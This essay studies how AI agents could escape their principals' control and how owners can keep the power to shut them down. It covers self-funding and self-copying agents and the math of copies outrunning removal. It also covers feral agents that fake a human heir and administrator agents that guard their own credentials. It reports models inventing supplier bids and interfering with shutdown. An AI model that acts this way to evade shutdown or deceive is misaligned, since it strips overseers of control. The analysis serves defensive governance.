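When Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026, it said x402 had processed more than 50 million transactions. By 21 April, according to Coinbase figures relayed by Eco, 69,000 active agents had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total. That averages about 30 cents a payment, or about 2,400 payments and $725 per agent.

The total agents had spent through x402 was small by the standards of ordinary business. At the imaginary broker's price of $2,000 a load, C.H. Robinson's 5,500 truckload orders a day would come to $11 million, so five days of orders would exceed that total.

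Transaction counts are also a poor measure of real trade. Somebody who controls two wallets can send the same cent back and forth a million times. This costs only the fees, but adds a million transactions and $10,000 to the totals. Developers make payments with no real customer when they test their software. Coinbase's totals don't separate either kind of payment from real trade. The public record shows addresses and amounts, but analysts have to guess whether a buyer and a seller are the same person.

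Allen and colleagues are cautious about demand in general, noting that cryptocurrency "lacks significant traction in the payments sector". They see promise in its use for payments by agents, because fees can be low and the system doesn't assume a human owner. But they want supporters to measure the advantages over conventional payment systems, not just show that such payments are possible. For now, most businesses that want an agent to pay suppliers can use a bank or a card, which also gives them more control.

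### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Some companies that build wallets for agents claim that an agent able to earn and spend its own money is autonomous. Allen and colleagues list this as a misconception and argue that it confuses two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. People who work on blockchains call a program autonomous if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down.

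A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI agent pay without waiting for a person to approve each transaction. The broker's payment agent already does this with a bank account. Today's agents have a good deal of autonomy in the AI sense, but a wallet doesn't make them more intelligent. It doesn't protect them from being shut down, because administrators can still switch off the servers they run on. A blockchain may treat an agent's payments like anyone else's, but Allen and colleagues regard this as a property of the payment system that doesn't especially benefit AI.

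This argument is convincing for a wallet on its own. If the broker closes the cloud account and no copy of the agent runs elsewhere, no program is left to sign payments from a wallet holding $50,000. Closing the account therefore stops the agent, though the broker loses the money in the wallet.

The argument is weaker if the agent can spend the money before anyone acts. It could rent a second server in advance and install a copy of itself there. The broker has no right to switch off a server it doesn't rent, and whoever does have that right would have to learn what the server was running and be willing to stop it. Elsewhere in the survey, Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" and list as an open question how anyone could detect and shut them down on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority to intervene.

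If no human directs an AI agent's payments, it is unclear who its legal operator would be or whom to prosecute. In prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, the authorities treated the people who kept the service running as responsible for it.

The amount in the wallet affects how long such an agent could run without earning anything. A single H100 is enough to run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, $50,000 would keep the agent running for more than two years, and $200 would last 80 hours.

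## Agents that could pay for their own operation

A self-funding agent earns enough to cover its running costs, so it could keep paying for a computer instead of running out of money. The freight broker could not stop such an agent by withdrawing money, and closing the cloud account would stop it only if the agent had nowhere else to run.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine how close AI systems are to this kind of independence. The self-sovereign agent they describe works without ongoing human supervision, and obtains and spends the resources it needs without a fixed sponsor. It can also move or copy itself to other machines, so that no single company can easily shut it down, and it adapts its methods to changing circumstances. The researchers accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they consider one a near-term possibility.

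### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path to self-sovereignty into four levels. At each level after the first, the agent no longer needs something its principal used to provide.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it no longer needs from its principal | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools | Nothing yet | The principal, by ending the program or cancelling its credentials |
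| 2. Self-funding | Earn, hold and spend enough to cover its costs | Money | The company that hosts it, by closing its account |
| 3. Self-copying | Start copies on other computers and pass on its keys and memory | Any particular computer or cloud account | Hosts, if they remove copies faster than new ones start; a lack of paid work |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own methods and code | Staff who maintain it | The same as level 3, though the agent may adapt; a faulty update |

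An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating cost:

expected revenue ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

It reaches level 3 when new copies start faster than anyone removes old ones.

A level 2 agent must hold its own wallet key. It would be more independent if it used an open-weight model, especially as the hardware needed to run one shrinks. The agent does not gain a legal identity at any level.

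In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes blockchain systems to replace most of what people now hold on an agent's behalf. Owners of computing hardware would list their machines on a blockchain, and agents would bid for time on them and pay from their own wallets. An agent could use a public record of its completed work as collateral for loans. This is a design rather than a working economy, and hardware owners could still unplug their machines.

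A developer may also keep some control over a self-funding agent and its copies. If they all share one wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them by emptying it. Alternatively, each copy could have its own wallet and send the developer part of its surplus, but the developer could not then cut off the copy's funds. Copies could also keep everything they earn. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements, which pay the developer, to appear before the third. A broker that wants both this income and the ability to stop its agents should choose the shared wallet.

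### A break-even case

Suppose an agent costs $35 a day to run. Qu and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5, which would come to $24 a day. The other $11 covers a server, tools, fees and failed attempts. The agent attempts two $100 jobs a day, and clients pay only for work they accept. It therefore needs an acceptance rate of

35 / (2 × 100) = 17.5 percent.

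Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on real freelance projects. When it launched in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them. At that rate, the agent in the example would earn $5 a day and have a net loss of $30 a day, so savings of $1,000 would last about 33 days.

| Jobs accepted | Daily revenue | Daily result after $35 in costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5.00 | −$30.00 |
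| 8.3% | $16.60 | −$18.40 |
| 15.8% | $31.60 | −$3.40 |
| 17.5% | $35.00 | $0 |
| 25% | $50.00 | +$15.00 |

An agent needs a regular surplus as well as a reserve to keep operating. If it only breaks even on average, with a 17.5 percent acceptance rate, it has about a 15 percent chance of earning nothing in its first five days, which would use up savings of $175. However large its initial savings, it will eventually have a run of rejections long enough to bankrupt it.

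Model costs are falling. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the model cost in the example fell from $24 to $8 a day, the agent would break even at 9.5 percent.

The price of simple work may fall too. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that the number of entry-level projects on the freelance marketplace Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026. Upwork acknowledged that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Its contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 percent year on year in the first quarter, but the average income from each fell by 13 percent. A similar fall would cut the price of a $100 job to $87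 and raise the break-even rate to about 20 percent.

Cheaper models also help everyone who competes with the agent, including clients who decide to do the work themselves. A human freelancer can use the same model, has a bank account and a name, and can meet the client. To earn a lasting surplus, a self-funding agent would need some advantage over such people.

### Earnings from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200, while the average payment was $632.60. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

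Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5. The best score is close to the 17.5 percent in the example.

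But these models cost more to run than the agent in the example. The researchers let them spend up to $50 on each project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose prices are higher. The table compares these limits with each model's success rate multiplied by the average and median payments.

| Model | Expected revenue per project, average payment | Expected revenue per project, median payment | Spending limit per project |
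|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | $40 | $13 | $50 |

Only Opus 4.8 would earn enough to cover its spending limit, and only if its accepted projects paid as much as the average. The comparison is rough because the researchers set the limits higher than most projects would need, so actual costs were lower, and because the accepted projects may have paid more or less than the others.

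The index also leaves out some of the hardest parts of freelancing. Scale Labs excluded projects that require direct contact with clients, but a self-funding agent would have to find clients, agree terms and collect payment. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this index and two similar tests to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models had attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none had met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

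Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could specialise in the few kinds of work it does profitably, and perhaps run only when such work is available. The results give this argument some support. In the early tests, the successes clustered in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. In *APEX Benchmarks*, which reports the company Mercor's own tests, the model Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5 percent on tasks from banking, law and consulting. However, clients in those fields often want a firm they can hold responsible for mistakes, and the agent could not take on that responsibility in its own name.

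Evidence of agents earning money from narrow work is still limited. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post whose writer described an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, less than the agent in the example would need. A person had also built the agent and chosen its business.

### Earnings from running a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs began Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. According to IntuitionLabs, a technology consultancy, the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. According to Anthropic, one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude replied only that it would keep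 the request in mind. Anthropic later reported better results with newer models and better tools. A similar kiosk at a newspaper's office did worse. Futurism reports that the agent in charge started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs tried a larger version in April 2026. An agent called Luna, which uses Claude models, runs a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles and prints. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account and gave Luna a debit card, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a report in the German trade publication etailment, put revenue after about five months at $20,000, roughly what the AI alone had cost. Five months' rent would add $37,500, so the shop would have needed nearly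 three times its revenue to cover those two costs, before wages and stock.

Reports differ on the total loss. etailment says that just over $60,000 of the budget remained, while Entrepreneur had earlier reported that the shop had lost $62,000. One of them may have confused the money left with the money lost.

Luna would still depend on Andon Labs even if the shop made a profit. The founders hold the lease and funded the account, and their company formally employs the staff. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. They had also prompted the recommendation, because Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Qu and colleagues regard such unreliability over long periods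 as one of the main obstacles to self-funding agents.

Models do better in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a vending machine business for a year with simulated customers and suppliers. Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, or about $42 a day, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as Astra. Andon Labs' real machines have brought in much less. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales, before costs, of just over $14,000 for seven machines.

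The simulation also suggests that an agent could break even in ways that harm other people. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers in a run that set what was then a record score. An Andon Labs founder has said that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to maintain its income might turn to spam or fraud because they pay better than honest work. They think training could make this less likely but not rule it out.

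### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, which began in 2024, is closer to a self-funding system than the shops are. Its agents run in trusted execution environments and have their own wallets and social media accounts. They issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay their running costs, and they create successor agents.

Hu and Rong published a case study of the project in 2025. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), which shares an author with the study, summarises its findings. Under real market pressure, some agents survived and others died out. The agents exploited quirks in the platforms they used, and their descendants began to behave differently from one another, partly because of what they encountered on social media.

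The study shows that agents can raise money from the public and use it to keep running, but not that they can earn a steady income. People often buy such tokens hoping to resell them at a higher price, and that demand can disappear suddenly. Qu and colleagues note that most systems of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually tokens based on jokes, so one change in a platform's rules could end that income. Because the study covers only one project, it also can't show how often such agents would survive elsewhere.

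### Whether copies could outrun removal

A level 3 agent must be able to copy itself as well as earn money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models for the abilities this would need. The findings about identity checks that Allen and colleagues cite come from AISI's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which test whether a model can obtain resources, get hold of model weights, set up a copy on another computer and keep it running.

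Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to nine. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent, but that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

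One reason for this caveat is that an agent would have to complete every step. If there were four steps and it had an independent 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. Outside a test, companies may also notice a failed attempt and block the next one. But an agent might be able to retry, and newer models have since overtaken the ones AISI tested.

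An agent also needs money to copy itself. Suppose each copy has 25 percent of its jobs accepted and so saves $15 a day, and starting another copy costs $300 for a deposit and a small reserve. Each copy could then start a new one about every 20 days. The number of copies would tend to grow if hosts took an average of 30 days to find and remove each one, and to shrink to zero if they took an average of 15.

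Even a growing family of copies could die out through bad luck. In a standard model where copies start and disappear independently at random, and starts are more frequent than removals,

chance of dying out = (removal rate / starting rate)ⁿ,

where n is the number of copies at the beginning. With one copy, a start every 20 days and a removal every 30, the chance is two-thirds. With ten copies it is under 2 percent, so early removal is far more effective than late removal.

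The copies would not be fully independent. If they shared a wallet, a vendor or a job site, one company might be able to stop them all at once. They would also compete with each other for the same work, which would reduce their savings and slow copying.

### Rare or impossible?

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. They answer that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent could spread its copies over several companies and countries, and would need only a few willing hosts. With its own wallet, it would not depend on any one sponsor. Some people might also launch such agents as an experiment or out of malice, and the threat of a lawsuit might not deter them.

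This is convincing as a claim about what somebody could attempt, but Qu and colleagues' own conditions blur the line between how common such agents are and whether they exist at all. For example, strict identity checks might leave an agent with only the more expensive hosts. If this raised its costs from $35 to $60 a day, it would need 30 percent of its jobs to be accepted to cover them. Similarly, if copies were removed faster, the agent would have to copy itself faster. If controls made either condition fail everywhere, every family of copies would eventually disappear.

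Even under strong controls, people could launch new agents. If they launched 12 a year and each lasted a month, an average of one would be running at any time. The number might therefore never fall permanently to zero, but the agents would exist only because people kept replacing them.

Qu and colleagues also argue that a few such agents could matter a great deal, as early computer viruses did. That is a good reason for governments to pay attention. The researchers suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, making fully automated participation in markets more expensive, and requiring customers to prove they are human in sensitive settings.

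The freight broker's position depends more on how common such agents are. The broker's power to withdraw assets from its booking agent fails only if that agent can find paid work, a host and a wallet that nobody else controls. A few self-sovereign agents elsewhere might defraud the broker, but they would not stop it from shutting out its own agent.

### Agents whose owner has died or left

Somebody also has to carry out the withdrawal. If the broker's owner died and nobody took over, an ordinary agent would probably stop within weeks, when the bank froze the account or the cloud bill went unpaid. A self-funding agent would pay the bill and keep running.

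Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. An agent's owner may die or lose the keys that control it, or may be an online organisation whose members have stopped taking part. The blockchain does not record the change, and the agent continues to trade. Nobody checks whether it still does what its owner intended, and a court has nobody to summon.

Hu and Fangting also point out that an agent on a blockchain stops when it runs out of money, and that anyone who adds money to its wallet may be able to restart it, even decades later. If so, running out of money would be less final for an agent than for a company. But the agent would still need someone to supply a model and a machine to run it, and both might be gone by then.

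Their paper explores a remedy through a fictional technical standard dated 2035. The standard requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own standard, with language models helping to argue both sides. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agents, or hide a real death and keep the income. A valuable inheritance might give someone a reason to kill the owner. More checks would help, but each would bring back the kind of institution that blockchains are meant to avoid. In the last stage, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and creates a false human heir, through which it inherits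 itself.

None of this is evidence about how often agents will lose their owners, and the standard would apply only to agents whose developers adopted it. Hu and Fangting suggest that if nobody can shut an agent down, the businesses it uses would have to control it. For example, stablecoin issuers could freeze its funds, and other services could refuse to deal with it. They could act without knowing who owned the agent, but they would first have to learn that it was causing harm.

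An owner could make an agent less likely to keep running unattended by requiring regular renewal before launching it. A rule in the agent's wallet might send all the money to a named person, and so stop the agent, if the owner hasn't confirmed within the last 90 days that it should continue. The agent would have to be unable to change the rule, and the rule wouldn't reach money that the agent had already moved to another wallet.

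## Agents that run and guard the assets they depend on

An agent with no money of its own and nowhere else to run can still be hard to stop if its principal has put it in charge of the passwords, the alarms or the servers. Suppose the freight broker adds a fourth agent, an administrator that issues and cancels the other agents' credentials, sorts security alerts and manages the cloud account. The broker still owns or rents everything it did before, but it may now need the administrator's help to shut out an agent, including the administrator itself.

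### Legal rights and effective control

In *The property rights model*, Barzel (2012) distinguishes legal property rights from economic ones. A legal right is what the state assigns to a person, while an economic right is a person's expected ability to consume something or trade it. Barzel regards economic rights as what people want, and legal rights as a means of getting them. Someone who owns a bicycle on a street full of thieves has a weak economic right to it, even with proof of ownership.

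*Economic Property Rights*, a book chapter, develops this distinction and extends the economic meaning to any choice about a thing, including the choice to exclude others. According to the chapter, legal rights usually strengthen economic ones but are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for them. For example, a thief can use stolen goods without a legal right to them, and a person with a legal right to walk through Central Park at 11 at night may still be robbed there.

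Because economic rights depend on expectations, they can weaken without any change in the law. Suppose the broker's staff could remove the payment agent from the bank account within an hour in 95 emergencies out of 100. If the broker then lets the administrator manage the bank passwords, and can count on the administrator to cooperate in only 60 emergencies out of 100, the broker's control has fallen by more than a third, even though its contract with the bank hasn't changed.

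The legal right is still useful because it lets the owner get help from outsiders. If the broker's owner telephones the bank, the bank will listen after checking who is calling, because the account legally belongs to the broker. An administrator with every office password couldn't easily prevent that call, though it might interfere if the bank confirmed the caller's identity by sending a code to a mailbox the administrator reads.

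People can also divide the rights over a single asset. In the chapter's example, an employee may use an office but not transfer it. Similarly, the broker can let the payment agent spend from an account without letting it decide who else may spend from it. The broker gives up much more control if one agent can do both.

Cole and Grossman object in *The Meaning of Property Rights* that economists define property rights inconsistently, sometimes in ways that legal scholars and judges would not recognise, and that policy based on such definitions could turn out badly. Their warning applies here. No court would conclude that an agent had a right to the broker's account merely because nobody could lock the agent out. It is clearer to say that the agent controls the account but the broker has the right to it.

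### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often little influence on it.

In their model, a principal and an agent consider at least three projects that look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither side would choose a project without knowing more. When they investigate, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent does, it recommends the project it prefers, and the principal approves it because one she chose herself might be worse.

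Suppose the broker must choose a carrier for a regular route. Its own inquiry succeeds in 20 percent of cases, and the booking agent's succeeds in 90 percent.

| Who finds out what the carriers are worth | Chance | Who effectively decides |
|---|---|---|
| The broker, whatever the agent learns | 20% | The broker |
| Only the agent | 80% × 90% = 72% | The agent |
| Neither | 80% × 10% = 8% | Nobody, so the broker signs no contract |

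The broker has formal authority in every case, and the agent has real authority in 72 percent of them.

How much this costs depends on how closely the agent's preferences match the broker's. Let B be the value to the broker of the best contract, and let α be the fraction of B that the broker gets on average from the agent's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the broker expects

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

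If B is $1,000 a month and α is 0.7, this comes to $200 + $504 = $704. If the broker gave the agent an irrevocable right to choose, and the success rates stayed the same, the broker would expect $650. The right to overrule is therefore worth $54 a month, because it changes the outcome only in the 18 percent of cases where both the broker and the agent have found the answer.

Aghion and Tirole assume that the two sides' interests overlap enough for approval to make sense. A principal cannot assume this once its incentives for the agent have failed. If a fault in the booking agent made its favourites cost the broker $500 a month on average, and the broker went on approving them, it would expect to lose $160 ($200 − $360). It would do better to reject everything it had not checked itself, but it would first have to learn about the fault.

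Overload and urgency both give subordinates more real authority, according to Aghion and Tirole. If the broker's staff took on so much other work that their inquiries succeeded only 5 percent of the time, the agent would decide 85.5 percent of cases. In the model, a busy principal benefits because an agent that expects to be overruled less often has more reason to look for good projects. This benefit may not apply to an AI agent, which probably searches just as hard whether or not somebody checks its work. In that case, the broker would lose less by supervising closely, though it would still use staff time.

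A principal can also let an agent act first and reverse its decisions afterwards. Aghion and Tirole show that when reversal is costly, the principal will intervene only if the stakes are high enough. If cancelling a booking costs a broker $300 in fees and apologies, the broker will let its agent's $150 overpayment stand even when it notices.

The decision to shut out an agent follows the same pattern. Suppose the broker suspects the payment agent and asks the administrator to investigate. If the administrator is much better informed than the staff, its recommendation will usually settle the matter. This works well if the administrator is sound, but not if the administrator is the suspect, because it would then be judging whether to shut itself out.

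### Lent decisions and access to resources

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that decision rights inside a firm are only lent. A boss who lets a manager decide can still overturn the decision, so delegation is a promise not to interfere. The boss keeps the promise if the manager's future cooperation is worth more than the gain from breaking it. For example, overruling a manager might gain the boss $5,000 today but cost $500 a month in lost initiative. If they expect to work together for more than ten months, the boss does better not to overrule the manager.

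An AI agent is unlikely to resent losing authority, and the broker could start a copy with no memory of the dispute. The broker can therefore take back authority it has lent without damaging a relationship. But while a boss can take back a decision from a manager just by saying so, the broker may have to change dozens of settings that only the administrator has touched for a year.

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that a firm gives people power by regulating who has access to its critical resources, as well as by deciding who owns them, so someone who owns nothing can still become important. Access can be a better incentive than ownership because it gives people power only if they make the right investment. For example, a dispatcher with access to the customer list gains from it only by learning to use it well. Ownership may instead discourage people from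 specialising.

*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) gives the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors, worried about the agency's direction, tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and important clients and many key executives went with him. The shareholders owned the company, but the staff and clients had grown used to working with him and were much less productive without him.

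An administrator agent could become just as central. After a year, the other agents might rely on permissions it had arranged and small programs it had written, none of which anyone on the staff understood. Although it couldn't take the customers with it, removing it might stop everything else. That would make switching more expensive for the broker, who would therefore tolerate a larger loss before replacing the agent.

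Rajan and Zingales think Saatchi and Saatchi's directors should have paid attention much earlier to who reported to whom and who saw which clients. The broker could do the equivalent by deciding which agent may use which system, and by making sure more than one agent or employee can do each job.

### One withdrawal, from the alert to the power switch

At seven on a Friday evening, the bank notices that the payment agent has paid $38,000 on forged invoices to an account opened that week. Removing the agent takes up to five steps.

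| Step | A person can do it alone if | It depends on the administrator if |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The bank calls the owner's mobile phone | The warning goes to an inbox that the administrator sorts |
| Decision | The owner can see the payments on the bank's website | The owner has only the administrator's summary |
| Credential removal | The owner has a separate login that can remove other users | The administrator keeps the passwords, or can issue new ones |
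| Network block | An employee can block the agent's traffic in the cloud account, or the cloud company will do it on request | Only the administrator can change the network rules |
| Power | Someone can stop the machine | The software that stops machines, or unlocks the server room, takes orders from the administrator |

If the payment agent is faulty and the administrator is not, the second arrangement may be better, because the administrator could cancel the credentials within seconds, even when the owner is away. But the broker's right to exclude an agent depends on that same agent if the administrator is the faulty one, if the payment agent can give it instructions, or if both run on the same model and accept the same forged invoice.

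The later steps matter because the earlier ones can leave the payment agent with some access. It might have a second password that the staff have forgotten, or stay logged in for some hours after they cancel the first. Blocking its network traffic would stop it from using the second password or the open login. The last step is the least useful to this broker, which owns no data centre.

The broker needs one complete route from the alert to an effective block that avoids the agent and everything the agent can change. A weakness at any step breaks the route. If the alert, the information for the decision and the removal of credentials all pass through the administrator, and each works 90 percent of the time, all three work only about 73 percent of the time. Adding a separate route for staff that works 80 percent of the time reduces the chance that both routes fail to about 5 percent, assuming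 they fail independently. A staff route that begins with a password the administrator keeps adds almost no protection.

### Roman slaves and Egyptian slave soldiers

In two historical cases, people with few or no property rights ran valuable assets for their owners. Slavery was a grave wrong in both, and the comparison with AI is only about control.

A Roman slave could not legally own property, but many masters let slaves manage a fund called a *peculium*, which could include a shop, money or other slaves. The master still owned the fund and could take it back. Someone who traded with the slave could usually recover debts from the master only up to the value of the fund, unless the master had ordered the deal or profited from it. This rule limited what a master could lose through a bad manager, much as a small payment account limits what the broker can lose.

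Masters also relied on incentives. According to Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Freedom*, they tended to use physical punishment for simple manual work and rewards for complex tasks that required thought and initiative. Some slaves earned enough to buy their freedom, and then became wealthy and influential. But a slave who ran a shop did not usually become its owner by refusing to leave, because magistrates and soldiers who did not take orders from the slave would have enforced the master's claim.

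In thirteenth-century Egypt, the soldiers themselves were slaves or former slaves. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as cavalry, known as Mamluks. Masters usually freed the Mamluks after training, and Mamluk commanders could become rich, but none had a claim to the throne.

Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a crusade under Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. The Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders and capture Louis the following spring. Al-Salih's son and successor, Turanshah, began to promote his own followers over his father's men, and in May 1250 a group of Mamluks killed him. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517.

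The soldiers' job seems to matter more than their legal status. The members of Rome's Praetorian Guard were free men, and in 193 they killed the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne. The shop manager relied on other people's force to protect the asset he controlled, while the Mamluks and the Praetorians were themselves the armed force.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove her, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite research showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. But they argue that the usual account leaves out the fact that generals who seize power must then face the enemy the army was meant to fight.

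In their model, a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. His strength s is his competence multiplied by those resources, on a scale where the ruler's own defences count as 1. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). An outside threat of size T then arrives, and the general defeats it with probability s/(s + T). Personal rule is worth 1 to him, loyal service is worth b, and a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

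T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

Suppose that s is 4, b is 0.25 and c is 0.3.

| Outside threat | Expected value of loyalty | Expected value of a coup | What the general does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 | Stays loyal |
| 1 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 | Attempts a coup |

An army that is safe for the ruler when the enemy is strong becomes dangerous to her when the enemy is weak. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can avoid a coup by adjusting the general's resources. If she knows that T is 1, she can keep his strength below about 2.2, and he will stay loyal. Coups happen in the model when only the general knows the threat. A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is large builds a strong army, and the general turns on her if the threat is actually small. A ruler who expects a small threat stays safe from the general but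 may lose to the enemy.

With the same b and c, a guard with strength below about 1.2 never rebels, whatever the threat. The Roman shop manager was far below that level when measured against everyone who would enforce the master's claim, and the Mamluks were far above it. By May 1250 the Mamluks had also just beaten the invaders, so the threat had fallen but their strength had not. This fits the first part of the model better than the second, because Turanshah knew about the victory too. His problem was probably that he could not shrink an army within weeks, whereas the ruler in the model sets the army's size before the general acts.

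Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also be disloyal by failing to defend the ruler against an uprising. A security agent could fail the broker in the same way. It could let the loss continue just by filing the bank's warning under routine messages, without seizing anything.

The analogy between soldiers and AI agents fails in several places. A general in the model wants to rule and weighs the risks, but a faulty agent may not want to rule and may be impossible to deter. An army can seize what it needs, whereas the administrator stops running when a cloud company shuts down its machine. The broker can also restore a sound copy of an agent from a backup, which a sultan could not do with a regiment.

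The most important difference is that the bank, the cloud company, the police and the courts would all help the broker against its own administrator, whereas the sultan lived in a palace surrounded by his guards. In this respect the broker is more like the Roman master. It would be more like the sultan if agents also ran the bank's fraud desk and the cloud company's support line, particularly if they all used the same model.

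McMahon and Slantchev also disagree with the common view that rulers should appoint loyal but incompetent officers. In their model, it is always better to appoint the most competent general and give him fewer resources, because competence costs the ruler nothing and resources are expensive. For the broker, this suggests using a good AI model with narrow permissions instead of a poor one with broad permissions. However, the general cannot increase his own resources. A capable administrator that can grant itself permissions could expand its own, so narrow initial permissions would not limit it for long.

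### How much agents already run

Some businesses already let agents start payments. Anthropic's September figure for the share of research and development that Claude leads was 26 percent. That may matter more for custody of the assets agents depend on, because such work can include the software that trains and runs the models. But the figure doesn't measure how often agents control the passwords, firewalls or servers that people would use to stop them. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so an agent in charge of those controls may not always use them to stop itself.

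### Separate custody

Separation of duties means that nobody who can carry out an action can also approve it or change the rules for it. Companies have long used it to prevent fraud, for example by having one clerk enter an invoice and another release the money. The broker could let the administrator cancel credentials but allow only staff to issue them. The administrator could still respond quickly to a stolen password at night, but it could not restore its own access or expand the payment agent's.

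Human custody takes much less staff time for permissions, which change rarely, than for daily work. If staff issue ten new credentials a month and each takes 15 minutes, they spend two and a half hours. If they instead approved each of the month's 200 payments, at ten minutes each, they would spend more than 33 hours and lose much of the benefit of having a payment agent.

A second AI agent could do some of the checking at less cost. It should run on a different vendor's model, since two copies of one model may share a fault. Even then, a clever forgery might fool both agents. Someone also has to control the checker's credentials.

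Requiring several people to approve a shutdown can delay it. Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate gains real authority when his superiors can intervene only unanimously. Suppose the broker has two managers and can reach each of them 80 percent of the time. A shutdown can go ahead promptly 64 percent of the time if both must approve it, and 96 percent of the time if either can order it. A sensible rule would let either manager stop an agent but require both to restart it. This would cause a few more needless stops and delay some payments to carriers, but that usually does less harm than leaving a dishonest agent connected to the bank.

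### Shutdown by people alone, and drills

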